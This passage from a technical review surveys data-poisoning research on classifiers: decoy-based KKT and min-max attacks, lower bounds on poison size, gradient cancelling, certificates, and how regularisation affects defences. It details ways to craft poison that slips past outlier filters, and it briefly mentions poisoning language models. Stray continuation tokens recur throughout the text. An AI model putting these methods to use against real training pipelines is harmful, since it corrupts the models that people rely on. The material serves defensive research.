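| Poison that the model fits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.25 + 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.256 |

The poison that the model never fits scores higher on combined loss, although the other attack produces five times the loss on clean data. When no model can fit both the clean points and a small amount of extreme poison, training minimizes total loss by fitting the clean points and misclassifying the poison. This raises the combined loss but barely changes the test error. Such poison also has the highest losses in the training set, so the loss filter discards it.

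The improved attack adds the decoy constraint to the search. In each round, the attacker considers only accepted points with a loss of at most 0.25 under θ_decoy, and looks for the one on which the current model has the highest loss. Training on points that the decoy fits well and the current model fits badly tends to move the model towards the decoy. Once the model reaches the decoy, no permitted point can have a loss above 0.25, so at ε = 3% the poison contributes at most 0.0075 to the combined loss. Any larger increase has to come from the clean data.

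As in the 2017 version, the attacker searches each label separately and takes the worse of the two points. This search determines how the poison is divided between the classes, so the attacker does not need a grid search over possible splits. The feasible set does not have to be convex, as long as the attacker can still find the worst point efficiently.

In practice, the poisoned points the algorithm selects are quite concentrated, although it doesn't restrict them to two locations. On text data, the attacker also uses the rounding constraint and repeated copies from the influence attack.

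With the decoy constraint, the upper bound from the same run covers only attacks whose points the decoy fits well, so it no longer certifies a defence against other attacks. Koh and colleagues leave open whether decoys could help produce tighter bounds.

The min-max attack also keeps an assumption from 2017 that the test data come from the same distribution as the clean training data. It needs this assumption because it maximises training loss as a stand-in for test loss. The KKT and influence attacks don't need it, so they would still suit an attacker whose test set is quite unlike the training set, such as one who wants a fake-news classifier to label every page from one website as real.

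### Damage and running time

Koh and colleagues compared the attacks at ε = 3%, without refitting. The errors below are again the lowest that each attack achieved across the five filters.

| Attack | Test error on Enron | Test error on IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.6% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
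| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

On Enron, the min-max attack's 124 poisoned e-mails raise the number of mistakes from about 30 to about 245 out of 1,035. On IMDB, 750 poisoned reviews cause about 4,300 additional mistakes on 25,000 test reviews.

The IMDB result is higher than the 23% error that Steinhardt and colleagues reached with the same amount of poison, but the defences differed. Their attack had to pass the sphere and slab filters together, with thresholds that removed about 30% of the clean data. The later attacks were tested against one filter at a time, and each filter removed only 5% of each class. Some of the increase may therefore come from the weaker filtering.

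The KKT attack's advantage over the influence attack is clearer in speed than in damage. On Enron, the influence attack with refitting does about as much damage as the KKT attack without refitting. But the KKT attack reached 17% error more than 600 times as fast, using two processor cores, while the influence attack also had a graphics card. The influence attack spends most of its time on the inverse-Hessian calculation, which it repeats at every step of a nonconvex search. Both decoy attacks replace that search with convex problems.

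The 17% target makes the min-max attack look somewhat slower than it is. The attack took 28 minutes to process its first decoy, and the result already caused an error of 23.0%. An attacker who wants the most damage might well prefer the min-max attack, while one who wants to try many decoys quickly would use the KKT attack.

The best evidence that decoys matter is a test in which Koh and colleagues ran the basic min-max attack on Enron without them, keeping the improved version's rounding constraint and repeated copies. The loss filter held the error to 10.0%, whereas the full attack caused an error of at least 23.7% under every filter. A defender who tested the loss filter only against the 2017 attack would have found it effective.

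The researchers also tried the min-max attack on the full MNIST dataset, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in ten classes. With 3% poison, or 1,800 images, the error rose from 7.5% to 15.2% under the sphere filter and 13.7% under the loss filter. The influence attack had hardly affected the two-class version, but that version contains only the digits 1 and 7, which are unusually easy to separate. The full dataset includes pairs that are harder to separate, such as 4 and 9, which Suya and colleagues found easier to poison.

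### Ambitious decoys

Koh and colleagues found that an attack aimed at a decoy with very high test error sometimes did more damage, even though it fell short, than one that exactly reached a decoy with lower test error. The attacker therefore can't choose a decoy by attainability or test error alone. Instead, the attacker can build an attack for each candidate, run it against the filters and keep the best. This is practical with the KKT attack because each attempt takes little computation.

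The attacker still depends on the list of candidates. All 48 Enron decoys come from the same recipe of flipping test labels, and solving for the poison more accurately will not find a more damaging model that the recipe never generates. Another weakness is that the recipe does not account for the filter. It worked against filters that remove 5% of each class, but Koh and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail against more sophisticated defences. If a filter were so strict that the attacker could not reach any candidate or even gain by aiming for one, the attacker would have to account for the feasible set when choosing the decoy, and would face part of the original bilevel problem again.

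## How close known attacks come to the worst case

The KKT and min-max attacks raise the test error on Enron from 3% to about 23%, but their design doesn't rule out a more damaging attack with the same 124 e-mails. An attack built around decoy parameters can fall short of the worst case because the attacker picks a decoy that does less damage than another would, or picks a good one but fails to make the defender learn it. Researchers now know a good deal about the second problem but much less about the first.

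### Convergence to a chosen model

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, take the decoy as given and build the poison one point at a time:

1. Train a model θ_t on the clean data and the poison collected so far.
2. Find the valid point (x, y) on which the loss of θ_t exceeds the decoy's loss by the most.
3. Add that point to the poison and return to step 1.

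This attack resembles the improved min-max attack, in which the attacker looks for the point with the highest loss among those where the decoy's loss is within a fixed limit. Here the attacker subtracts the decoy's loss from the loss being maximised, so there is no limit to choose. The attacker also doesn't have to fix the number of poisoning points in advance, whereas with the KKT attack they have to start again for each new number.

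Step 2 also measures progress. Suya and colleagues define the distance from one model to another as

D(θ₁, θ₂) = max over valid (x, y) of [ℓ(θ₁; x, y) − ℓ(θ₂; x, y)].

If the distance D(θ_t, θ_decoy) is 0.01, the current model's loss exceeds the decoy's by at most 0.01 on any valid input. The distance is not symmetric, but for the hinge loss, closeness in one direction provably implies closeness in the other, up to a constant factor, and the two weight vectors are then close too.

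Let C(θ) be the total loss of θ on the n clean points plus n times the regularisation term, and let θ_c be the model trained on clean data alone. Suya and colleagues prove that, among the models trained while adding T points, at least one satisfies

D(θ_t, θ_decoy) ≤ [Regret(T) + C(θ_decoy) − C(θ_c)] / (γT).

The proof treats repeated retraining as an online learning algorithm called follow-the-leader, which always picks the model with the lowest total loss so far. Its regret grows only as fast as log T, so the distance shrinks roughly as (log T)/T, although the abstract gives a slower rate of 1/√T. The difference C(θ_decoy) − C(θ_c) is the extra loss the decoy incurs on clean data. A decoy with low clean loss therefore takes fewer points to approach, which supports the method Koh and colleagues used to find decoys.

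The theorem requires a convex loss with bounded slope and a strongly convex regularisation term. SVMs and logistic regression qualify if the features are bounded. The decoy must also be attainable, meaning that some training set, however strange, would produce it under the defender's regularisation. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the decoy. The proof assumes that γ is positive, but it can be zero for a decoy at the edge of what training can produce, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

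The larger limitation for a defender is that T can be as large as necessary, so the theorem doesn't identify the most damaging attack with 3% poison.

### The fewest points that could produce a decoy

The same paper contains a lower bound on the number of poisoned points. The defender learns the decoy only if no other model has a lower total loss on the combined data. Take any rival model θ. If the rival does better on the clean data, the poison has to make up the difference, and each poisoned point can contribute only so much. The attacker therefore needs at least

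[C(θ_decoy) − C(θ)] / [D(θ, θ_decoy) + (λ/2)(‖θ‖² − ‖θ_decoy‖²)]

points. Suppose the decoy's total on the clean data is 60 higher than the rival's, and no valid point favours the decoy by more than 5. Eleven points can make up at most 55, so the attacker needs at least 12. Every rival gives a valid lower bound, and the attack produces a new rival each time it retrains, so Suya and colleagues compute the bound for all of them and keep the highest.

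The attack was tested without any filter, and the table gives the results for SVMs. The proven minimum applies to the model the attack actually produced. The last column gives the error the KKT attack caused with the same decoy and number of points.

| Dataset | Error intended for the decoy | Points added (share of clean data) | Proven minimum | Test error | KKT test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
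| MNIST-1-7 | 5% | 1,737 (13%) | 874 | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 10% | 5,458 (42%) | 3,850 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 15% | 6,192 (48%) | 4,904 | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Dogfish | 10% | 32 (1.8%) | 15 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| Dogfish | 20% | 89 (4.9%) | 45 | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Dogfish | 30% | 169 (9.4%) | 83 | 28.3% | 28.2% |

The attack used at most about twice the minimum number of poisoning points. On the Adult census data, where the attacker wanted the model to misclassify one group of low-income people, it used only 12% to 16% more than the minimum. So once the attacker has chosen a target model, a better choice of points would gain little.

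For SVMs, the KKT attack does about as well as the new attack on overall error, but its results are erratic. On one Adult group, it cut the model's accuracy to 1.1% with 80% of the points but only to 15.4% with all of them. For logistic regression, the KKT attack fails almost completely. With 181 points on Dogfish, the new attack caused an error of 27.5%, while the KKT attack left the error at 0.5%, below the clean model's 1.5%. The KKT problem isn't convex for logistic loss, and the solver gets stuck. Step 2 of the new attack isn't convex either, but it involves only one point at a time, and an approximate search with random restarts works well enough. An approximate search can't give the true value of D, so Suya and colleagues report lower bounds only for SVMs.

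This doesn't show that the decoys were well chosen. In the 2023 study of why some datasets resist poisoning, attacks with access to the test data raised the error on Dogfish to 31.8% with 3% poison, or 54 points. The 2020 attack needed 169 points to reach 28.3%. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but the gap between the number of points the 2020 attack used and the proven minimum is too small to explain a threefold difference. A better choice of decoy model probably explains much of it.

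The lower bound could also be used to measure how well a filter works, although Suya and colleagues leave defences to future work. If the feasible set is fixed and the filter keeps the clean data, the attacker can choose only points inside the set, so the maximum in the denominator falls. In the example above, if a filter reduced the maximum amount by which any one point can favour the decoy from 5 to 2, the attacker would need at least 30 poisoning points instead of 12.

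### Thresholds for logistic regression and neural networks

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked a similar question about models of any kind: what poisoned fraction does an attacker need to produce given parameters θ? They call θ reachable if the loss gradients on the clean and poisoned data cancel out:

g_clean + ε g_poison = 0,

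where each g is an average gradient at θ. Apart from the regularisation term, this is the condition that the KKT attack tries to satisfy.

For binary logistic regression, multiplying both sides by θ gives a threshold. A poisoned point with margin m contributes −m/(1 + eᵐ) to θᵀg_poison. This is never below −0.278, the value at a margin of about 1.28. A point with a smaller positive margin gives little reason to enlarge the weights, and the model already fits a point with a large margin. The attacker therefore needs

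ε ≥ τ = θᵀg_clean / 0.278

whenever θᵀg_clean is positive. This quantity is the rate at which the clean loss rises as all the weights grow in proportion, so it is large for a model that is confidently wrong. If it is 0.3, the attacker has to add more poisoned points than there are clean ones, however extreme their features. A defender can compute τ in one pass over the clean data, without training anything.

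Lu and colleagues prove that if features can take any value, an attacker above the threshold can always satisfy the condition. With a filter or limits on features, the attacker must still be above the threshold, but that may not be enough. Least-squares regression has no threshold, because a point far enough away can pull on the weights with any strength.

The threshold τ applies only to one exact set of weights. Halving all the weights of a logistic regression lowers τ without changing the model's predictions. For one decoy trained on the ten digits of MNIST, halving the weights lowered the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54. With 3% poison, an attack aimed at the halved decoy lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points, compared with 23 for the original. A defender who computed τ = 1.15 and concluded that the damage was out of reach would have been wrong.

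Lu and colleagues construct the poison with an attack called gradient cancelling. They start from a random sample of clean training points, keep the labels, and adjust the features by gradient descent to minimise ‖g_clean + ε g_poison‖². They obtain decoys by changing a trained model's weights directly, within a limit, in a direction that raises its loss. The next table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy the attack removed. MNIST here means all ten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TGDA is an attack the same three researchers published in 2022.

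| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | TGDA, ε = 3% | Gradient cancelling, ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% | Decoy itself | Reported τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 2.8 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 | 1.15 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.0% | 1.5 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 20.0 | 2.48 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.1 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 | 0.98 |
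| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 1.29 |

The comparison with TGDA shows that approximate attacks can understate the danger. The reported drop in a convolutional network's accuracy from 3% poison was about one percentage point in 2022 and nearly ten a year later.

When ε equalled the reported τ, the attack came within two points of the decoy's damage on every model. Much less poison was enough to cause most of that damage. For logistic regression, 10% poison, which is less than a tenth of τ, achieved 90% of the decoy's effect.

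The thresholds in the table are also about four times the proven minimum for ten classes. They come from the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues report because they found that it predicted their results better.

The MNIST results also depend on poisoned pixels with values outside the range of the clean images. Clipping the pixels to that range, a simple check on the data format, reduced the loss of accuracy at ε = 3% from about 23 points to 11 for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network.

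They then tested four defences on MNIST, with these results:

- **Sever** removes the points whose loss gradients stand out most along the main direction of variation. The researchers let it remove as many points as the attacker had added. For the convolutional network at ε = 3%, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 9.6 points to 5.6. It helped less against larger attacks: for logistic regression at ε = 10%, the loss fell only from 63.8 points to 59.8.
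- **The influence defence**, which discards points with a large estimated effect on the model, and **MaxUp**, which trains on the worst of several randomly altered copies of each point, recovered less than one point in every test.
- **Deep Partition Aggregation** splits the training data into many parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. With 1,200 parts and ε = 0.8%, it reduced the loss for the convolutional network from 2.8 points to 1.7. But the vote had an accuracy of only 95.5% before any attack, while the undefended network still had 96.4% after one. For logistic regression, the defence was worth having.

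The attack was designed to account for clipping but not the other defences, so an attacker who knew about them would probably do better. A 2026 report on language models found that poisoned training data survived eleven data-level defences.

### What is lost without convexity

For an SVM or regularised logistic regression, cancelling the gradient at the decoy parameters guarantees that training will end there. Neural networks have no such guarantee, so Lu and colleagues had to retrain each one from scratch to measure the poison's effect. The large drops in accuracy they measured show that the attack often works, but no theorem guarantees that it will work on other networks.

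The limits on the attacker are also weaker for neural networks. The lower bound of Suya and colleagues assumes that the defender finds the model with the lowest loss, but training a neural network may produce a model with higher loss, so an attacker might need fewer points than the bound requires. The threshold τ remains a necessary condition only if training runs until the gradient vanishes, and in practice people often stop earlier.

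A strong attack on a neural network shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but not how much worse it could be. To find an upper bound on the worst case, researchers have either returned to convex models or followed the training procedure step by step.

### Global optimisation for logistic regression

In November 2026 Costa and colleagues tried to find a provably optimal attack on logistic regression. As before, there is no filter and the attacker chooses only features between 0 and 1. The attacker's objective is the total logistic loss on the clean training data.

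The difficulty lies in the defender's optimality condition, where the strength of each point's pull, α = 1/(1 + eᵐ), is a curved function of its margin m and also multiplies the unknown features x̃ of each poisoned point. The reformulation has three steps:

1. Treat each α as a free variable between 0 and 1. For any α and m, the quantity log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α) + αm is at least zero, and it equals zero only when α is the correct strength.
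2. Require the sum of these quantities over all the points to be at most zero. Since none of them can be negative, every one must be zero, so every α is correct. The optimality condition turns the sum of the products αm into a multiple of ‖θ‖², so this requirement is a single convex inequality.
3. Replace the features of each poisoned point with h = αx̃. The optimality condition is then linear in the unknowns, and the limits 0 ≤ x̃ ≤ 1 become 0 ≤ h ≤ α.

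The attacker's objective also becomes concave, which suits maximisation. The only nonconvex part left is one equation for each poisoned point, αm = ỹθᵀh, which multiplies unknowns. A global solver handles such products by splitting the range of each variable into smaller intervals and enclosing the product between linear bounds on each. This gives an upper bound on the loss any permitted attack can cause, and the bound tightens as the intervals shrink.

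A fixed sphere filter would fit into this scheme, although Costa and colleagues don't include one. The condition ‖x̃ − μ‖ ≤ r becomes ‖h − αμ‖ ≤ αr, which is convex. If the poison can move the centroid μ, the condition contains new products of unknowns and is no longer convex.

Costa and colleagues used eight datasets of 214 to 4,601 observations, with 30% of each for training, and poisoned fractions from 5% to 20%. They first ran a fast local solver from five random starting points on each of five random splits of the data, then gave a global solver one hour per problem on a single split. The table shows four of the datasets. The drop in accuracy is the local solver's average over the five splits, and the losses come from the global solver. The gap is the amount by which the upper bound exceeds the best attack found.

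| Dataset | ε | Drop in test accuracy (points) | Highest loss found | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 5% | 1.4 | 45.6 | 73.8 | 62% |
| Biopsy | 20% | 9.9 | 78.8 | 134.1 | 70% |
| Banknote (counterfeits) | 5% | 13.2 | 210.0 | 248.6 | 18% |
| Banknote | 20% | 28.7 | 268.1 | 337.1 | 26% |
| Smarket (share prices) | 5% | 1.2 | 262.0 | 272.9 | 4% |
| Smarket | 20% | 0.3 | 267.9 | 311.8 | 16% |
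| Spambase (e-mail) | 5% | 26.0 | 913.0 | 967.4 | 6% |
| Spambase | 20% | 26.7 | 998.7 | 1,122.1 | 12% |

The largest drop in accuracy across all eight datasets was 0.29, on Banknote. Smarket is a poor test because even the model trained on clean data was right only 51% of the time.

None of the 128 global runs proved that it had found the best attack. With the new formulation, the gaps ranged from 4.2% to 78.3%. With the direct formulation, the solver never improved on a simple bound that requires no optimisation, and the gaps reached 227%.

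A gap can mean either that a better attack exists or that the upper bound is too high. Here, a high upper bound looks like the more likely explanation for much of the gap. Different formulations usually arrived at almost the same best loss, and even after Costa and colleagues tightened the ranges of the variables, each poisoned point's α could still lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1. This evidence is only indirect, because all the global runs used the same solver and may have missed the same attacks.

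Even a gap of zero would show only that an attack reaches the worst case for the logistic loss, which is a surrogate for accuracy. On Spambase, raising ε from 5% to 20% let the local solver increase the average total loss by 10%, from about 908 to 998, but the drop in accuracy grew only from 26.0 to 26.7 points. An attacker who measured progress by the loss would have overestimated the benefit of the extra poison.

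The size of the loss may explain why accuracy levelled off. Averaged over the 1,380 e-mails in the training set, the loss rose from 0.66 to 0.72. A model that gave every e-mail a 50% chance of being spam would have an average loss of 0.69. By ε = 10%, the poisoned model's predictions were almost uncorrelated with the true labels. To do much more damage, the attacker would have to make the model systematically wrong instead of uninformative. Costa and colleagues also point out that the attacker maximises loss on training data, while they measure accuracy on test data.

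The upper bounds guarantee little about how many points a poisoned model will misclassify. Each misclassified point has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, so dividing the bound by 0.69 gives a limit on the number of mistakes on the clean training data. For Biopsy at ε = 5%, the limit is about 106 mistakes on 205 training points, while the best known attack lowered test accuracy by 1.4 points. On Spambase, the limit is higher than the number of e-mails.

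### Certificates that follow training step by step

Certificates based on the training procedure don't require a convex loss. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, keep an interval for every weight of the model, wide enough to contain all the values that any permitted attack could produce. At each training step they do the following:

1. For each point in the batch, calculate the range of gradients it could have, given the current intervals.
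2. For each weight, find the n changes to the batch that would move it furthest in each direction, where n is the number of points the attacker may alter.
3. Widen the interval to cover both extremes.

When training ends, they check whether every model inside the intervals makes the same prediction. If so, no permitted attack could have changed it.

The method covers an attacker who alters up to n points within set limits or replaces up to n points. It also covers the removal of up to n points, which makes it useful to a defender whose data may already contain poison. If deleting any n points would leave a prediction unchanged, an attacker who added at most n points cannot have altered that prediction. By contrast, the 2017 certificate takes clean data as input.

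Sosnin and colleagues designed the method mainly for neural networks. The interval version usually adds less than twice the ordinary training time, so running time limits model size less than the intervals do, which grow too wide to be useful. They widen because each weight gets its own worst case, although no single set of n poisoned points could push every weight to its extreme at once. Each step also starts from the widened intervals of the last, so the error accumulates. The researchers often needed large batches or few passes through the data to obtain meaningful guarantees. They also describe a version based on mixed-integer programming, which combines continuous variables with yes-or-no decisions. It gives tighter intervals but takes far more computation.

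Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove the approximation altogether. They write the attacker's changes, every training step and the final predictions as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the most damaging attack and a proof that no other does more damage. The objective can be the number of test errors itself rather than a surrogate. Their attackers alter existing points within limits or replace them with any points from a bounded region.

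The method is limited to small problems. In theory it handles neural networks, but every experiment used a single linear layer and at most 320 training points. On Halfmoons, an artificial dataset with 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour which label flips were worst only for attacks of up to five flips. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100 and about 75 million ways to choose five, so exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as the number of flips grows.

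When the solver reaches its time limit, its current upper bound is still a valid certificate. In all these experiments, earlier methods that bound the training process approximately could not guarantee any test accuracy. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those in earlier work.

Both methods assume a fixed random seed and a fixed order of training data, so each certificate covers only one training run. Neither method models a filter. A defender could filter the data first and then certify training on what remains, but that certificate would not account for an attacker who changes which clean points the filter discards. The exact method could in principle include the sphere filter by adding a yes-or-no variable for each training point to record whether the filter keeps it. These variables would enlarge a problem that is already close to the solver's limit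 at 100 points.

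## Defenders who change regularisation, optimiser or loss function

All three of Koh and colleagues' attacks depend on the attacker knowing how the defender trains. A real defender might regularise more or less than the attacker expects, stop training early or use a different loss. Koh and colleagues tested such mismatches on the Enron spam data. They built the poison for an SVM with regularisation strength λ = 0.09, chosen by cross-validation on the clean data, and then trained the defender's model differently.

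The attacker may also be wrong about the test set. When the attacker optimised against the clean training data instead of the real test data, the error on Enron fell from 18.3% to 10.9% for the influence attack, from 22.6% to 16.5% for the KKT attack and from 23.7% to 19.0% for the min-max attack. The error fell the most for the influence attack because it uses the test set at every step, while the other two use it mainly to construct decoys.

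### Poison built for the wrong regularisation strength

Koh and colleagues varied the defender's regularisation strength λ from 0.009 to 0.9 while the attacker still assumed 0.09. Under the sphere filter, test error generally rose with λ. This filter's scores don't depend on the trained model, so it accepted the same poison each time, and only the learned weights differed. At λ = 0.009, the influence attack caused an error of less than 10%, about half of what it causes when the attacker assumes the correct λ. The min-max attack remained almost as effective, causing an error of 22%.

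Stronger regularisation made the attacks by Koh and colleagues more effective. Many defenders would expect the opposite, because regularisation limits how far any single point can move the weights. Koh and colleagues conclude that their attacks don't work by exploiting overfitting, since stronger regularisation would then have weakened them. They suggest that a strongly regularised model has trouble fitting the clean and poisoned points at the same time, so it fits the clean points less well and makes more test errors.

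An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose every honest point has two features. The first is 0.1 for points labelled +1 and −0.1 for points labelled −1, and the second is always 0. The attacker adds 3% poison at (−4, 4), all labelled +1. Solving the SVM's training problem exactly gives these results:

| λ | Weights on the two features | Margin of honest points | Margin of poison | Honest points misclassified |
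|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 5.27 and 5.52 | 0.53 | 1 | None |
| 0.09 | 0.41 and 0.66 | 0.04 | 1 | None |
| 0.9 | −0.02 and 0.13 | −0.002 | 0.60 | All |

With weak regularisation, the model can fit the poison by putting a large weight on the second feature, which does not affect predictions on honest points because their second feature is 0. Once the poison reaches a margin of 1, it exerts only part of its pull. At λ = 0.9, the penalty keeps the weights so small that no point reaches a margin of 1, and every point exerts its full pull. On the first feature, the poison's pull of 0.03 × 4 = 0.12 exceeds the honest points' opposing pull of 0.1, so the weight turns negative. Without poison, the model would classify every honest point correctly at all three regularisation strengths. Real data are more spread out, so the error would rise gradually instead of jumping from 0% to 100%.

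In the Enron experiment, Koh and colleagues measured total test error, which very strong regularisation can raise even without an attack, so some of the increase at high λ may be ordinary underfitting. They also used the same poison for every λ. An attacker who knew that the defender used λ = 0.009 would build different poison, so the influence attack's poor result at that value shows the benefit of surprising the attacker more than that of weak regularisation.

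### Why the loss filter gains most from a mismatch

Koh and colleagues also changed the optimiser and the loss function. In one test, the defender made a single pass over the data with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights a few examples at a time. In another, the defender trained with the logistic loss while the attacker assumed the hinge loss. All three attacks remained effective against four of the five filters, but the fifth, the loss filter, greatly reduced the damage in both tests.

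The loss filter is the only one of the five defences whose results depend on how the defender trains, because its scores come from a preliminary model. To get past the filter, an attacker has to predict that model correctly. For example, a model trained for a single pass through the data may not yet have fitted the poison, so the poison's loss may still be high.

Changing the loss function also changes how the filter ranks points that the model already classifies correctly:

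| Margin | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 |

A filter based on the hinge loss gives the same score to a poisoned e-mail with a margin of 1 and a clean one with a margin of 3. With the logistic loss, the poisoned e-mail scores about six times as high. This makes poison that only just satisfies the attacker's loss limit easier to detect, which probably explains some of the filter's gain.

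Stronger regularisation can help the loss filter for a similar reason. The model no longer fits some poisoned e-mails that it fitted at λ = 0.09, so the filter removes them. But the losses of honest points rise too, and the filter removes poison only if it is among the worst-fitted 5% of its class. In the invented example, raising λ to 0.9 increases the poison's loss from 0 to 0.40, but the honest points' loss rises to about 1, so the filter would still keep the poison.

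The min-max attack leaves the most margin for such changes because it limits the poison's loss under the decoy more strictly than the KKT attack does, and the influence attack sets no such limit. As λ rose above 0.09, the min-max attack at first became more damaging under the loss filter, while the other two did not. Koh and colleagues suspect that the stricter limit explains this, and they advise attackers to set conservative loss limits. An attacker who followed this advice might do some of the damage that the loss filter prevented in tests where the defender changed the optimiser or loss.

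### Relearning the regularisation strength on trusted data

In these experiments λ does not respond to the attack. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender would have to choose λ using data that include the poison. Others have studied a defender who holds back a small set of trusted points and uses them to choose λ again after the poison arrives. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, describe the attacker's problem as

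min over λ, max over D_p of L(θ̂; D_val),

where D_val is the trusted set and θ̂ is the model trained on the poisoned data with strength λ. The attacker knows the trusted set but cannot alter it. The researchers look for a solution by repeating three steps:

1. Train the model on the current data with the current λ.
2. Work backwards through the training run to find how the loss on the trusted set would change if the poison or λ changed.
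3. Move the poisoned points to raise that loss and adjust λ to lower it, keeping both within their permitted ranges.

In the formula as written, the defender commits to λ before the attacker responds. A real defender would tune λ after receiving the poisoned data, which is at least as good for the defender.

The 2021 experiments used logistic regression on three tasks: telling handwritten 0s from 8s, T-shirts from pullovers, and dogs from fish. Each had 512 training points and 171 trusted ones. The attacker replaced up to 85 training points, or 16.6% of the total, which corresponds to ε of about 20%. There was no filter, so only the permitted range of feature values constrained the poison. The researchers averaged the results over ten random splits of the data and compared four ways of setting λ:

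- **Very weak regularisation, or the strength that cross-validation selected on clean data.** Attacks were very effective against both.
- **Very strong regularisation.** The error rose only slightly as the attacker added poison, but the model underfitted and was clearly worse when there was no attack.
- **Relearned regularisation.** With no attack, the model did as well as with the strength chosen on clean data. Under heavy attack, it did about as well as with very strong regularisation.

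The relearned λ increased with the amount of poison. The researchers argue that earlier work, which kept λ fixed, was therefore too pessimistic about regularisation. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an earlier version of the study, includes a neural network with about 266,000 weights, trained on the dog and fish images. With very weak regularisation, its test error reached 12% when poison made up 16.6% of the training set. With relearned regularisation, the error rose moderately and levelled off at about 10% poison.

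The journal sequel, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023), used larger datasets and stronger attacks. It trained models on 5,000 points and let the attacker replace up to 1,750 (35%) of them. It tested L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared weights as in the SVM, and L1 regularisation, which penalises their absolute values. Relearning λ limited the damage about equally well with either. Relearning helped neural networks more than logistic regression, probably because a more flexible model gives the attacker more ways to distort the decision boundary. For logistic regression, λ rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off, so regularisation could compensate for only a limited amount of poison.

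A larger trusted set did not always reduce test error. The attacker in these experiments can see the trusted set, and a larger one makes it easier to design poison that also works on new data. With relearned regularisation, smaller trusted sets led to lower test error on the digit and clothing tasks but higher error on photographs of aeroplanes and frogs.

These results don't establish a limit on the damage, because the search finds only a local solution to the attacker's problem, which is harder when the defender relearns λ. A better search might find a stronger attack. The defender also needs trusted data. With 171 trusted points for 512 untrusted ones, the defender could simply train on the trusted points alone, so relearning λ is worthwhile only if it does better than that. The 2023 experiments are more convincing on this point because the trusted set was only a tenth the size of the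 training set on two of the three tasks.

### Whether the findings conflict

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation usually hurts the defender, while Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that it helps against strong attacks. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) supports the second finding. It reports attacks on strongly and weakly regularised versions of the same classifiers, again without a filter, trained on 500 images of handwritten 8s and 9s. The weakly regularised versions were consistently more vulnerable. A second test, on photographs of faces, gave mostly the same result, although the difference for logistic regression was not statistically significant.

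| | Koh and colleagues | *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* | Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Five, tested separately | None | None |
| Does the attacker know λ? | No, assumes 0.09 | Yes | Yes, and anticipates changes |
| How the defender sets λ | Fixed at several values | Fixed, strong or weak | Relearned on trusted data |
| Largest ε | 3% | 25% | About 20% |

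These studies mostly address different questions. Koh and colleagues asked what happens to existing poison when the defender changes λ, while the other two asked how much damage an attacker can do by designing new poison for each λ. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say their results can't be compared directly with Koh's because the threat models differ.

The range of λ may also matter. In the notation used here, the strongly and weakly regularised linear SVMs in the 2018 experiments had λ of about 0.2 and 0.00002. The weaker value is far below anything Koh and colleagues tried, although the scales aren't strictly comparable because pixels and word counts vary over different ranges. Very weak regularisation may make a model prone to overfitting, and very strong regularisation prevents it from fitting the clean data. The safest value would then lie in between and depend on the dataset. None of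 these studies tested this by varying λ with a filter in place and an attacker who adapts to each value.

In studies of other kinds of poisoning, too, regularisation sometimes helps the defender and sometimes the attacker. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a stronger penalty on gradients made backdoors in image classifiers less effective but always reduced test performance. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) describes a mathematical model of backdoors in which more regularisation tends to help the attacker at realistic settings. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that L1 and L2 penalties also helped the attacker when language models were fine-tuned on poisoned text through LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights). With these penalties, the attack was as strong on a large adapter as on much smaller ones.

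### Choosing λ and a loss threshold

A defender who relearns λ on trusted data doesn't need to know in advance whether raising or lowering it is safer. If strong regularisation makes the model fit clean data badly, as on Enron, relearning will lower λ. If the poison exploits a model that is too flexible, relearning will raise it. Relearning is therefore better than raising or lowering λ as a precaution. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues recommend repeating the adjustment regularly when training data may be untrusted. Ordinary cross-validation on the incoming data is a poor substitute because the held-out parts also contain poison, so a model can score well by fitting it.

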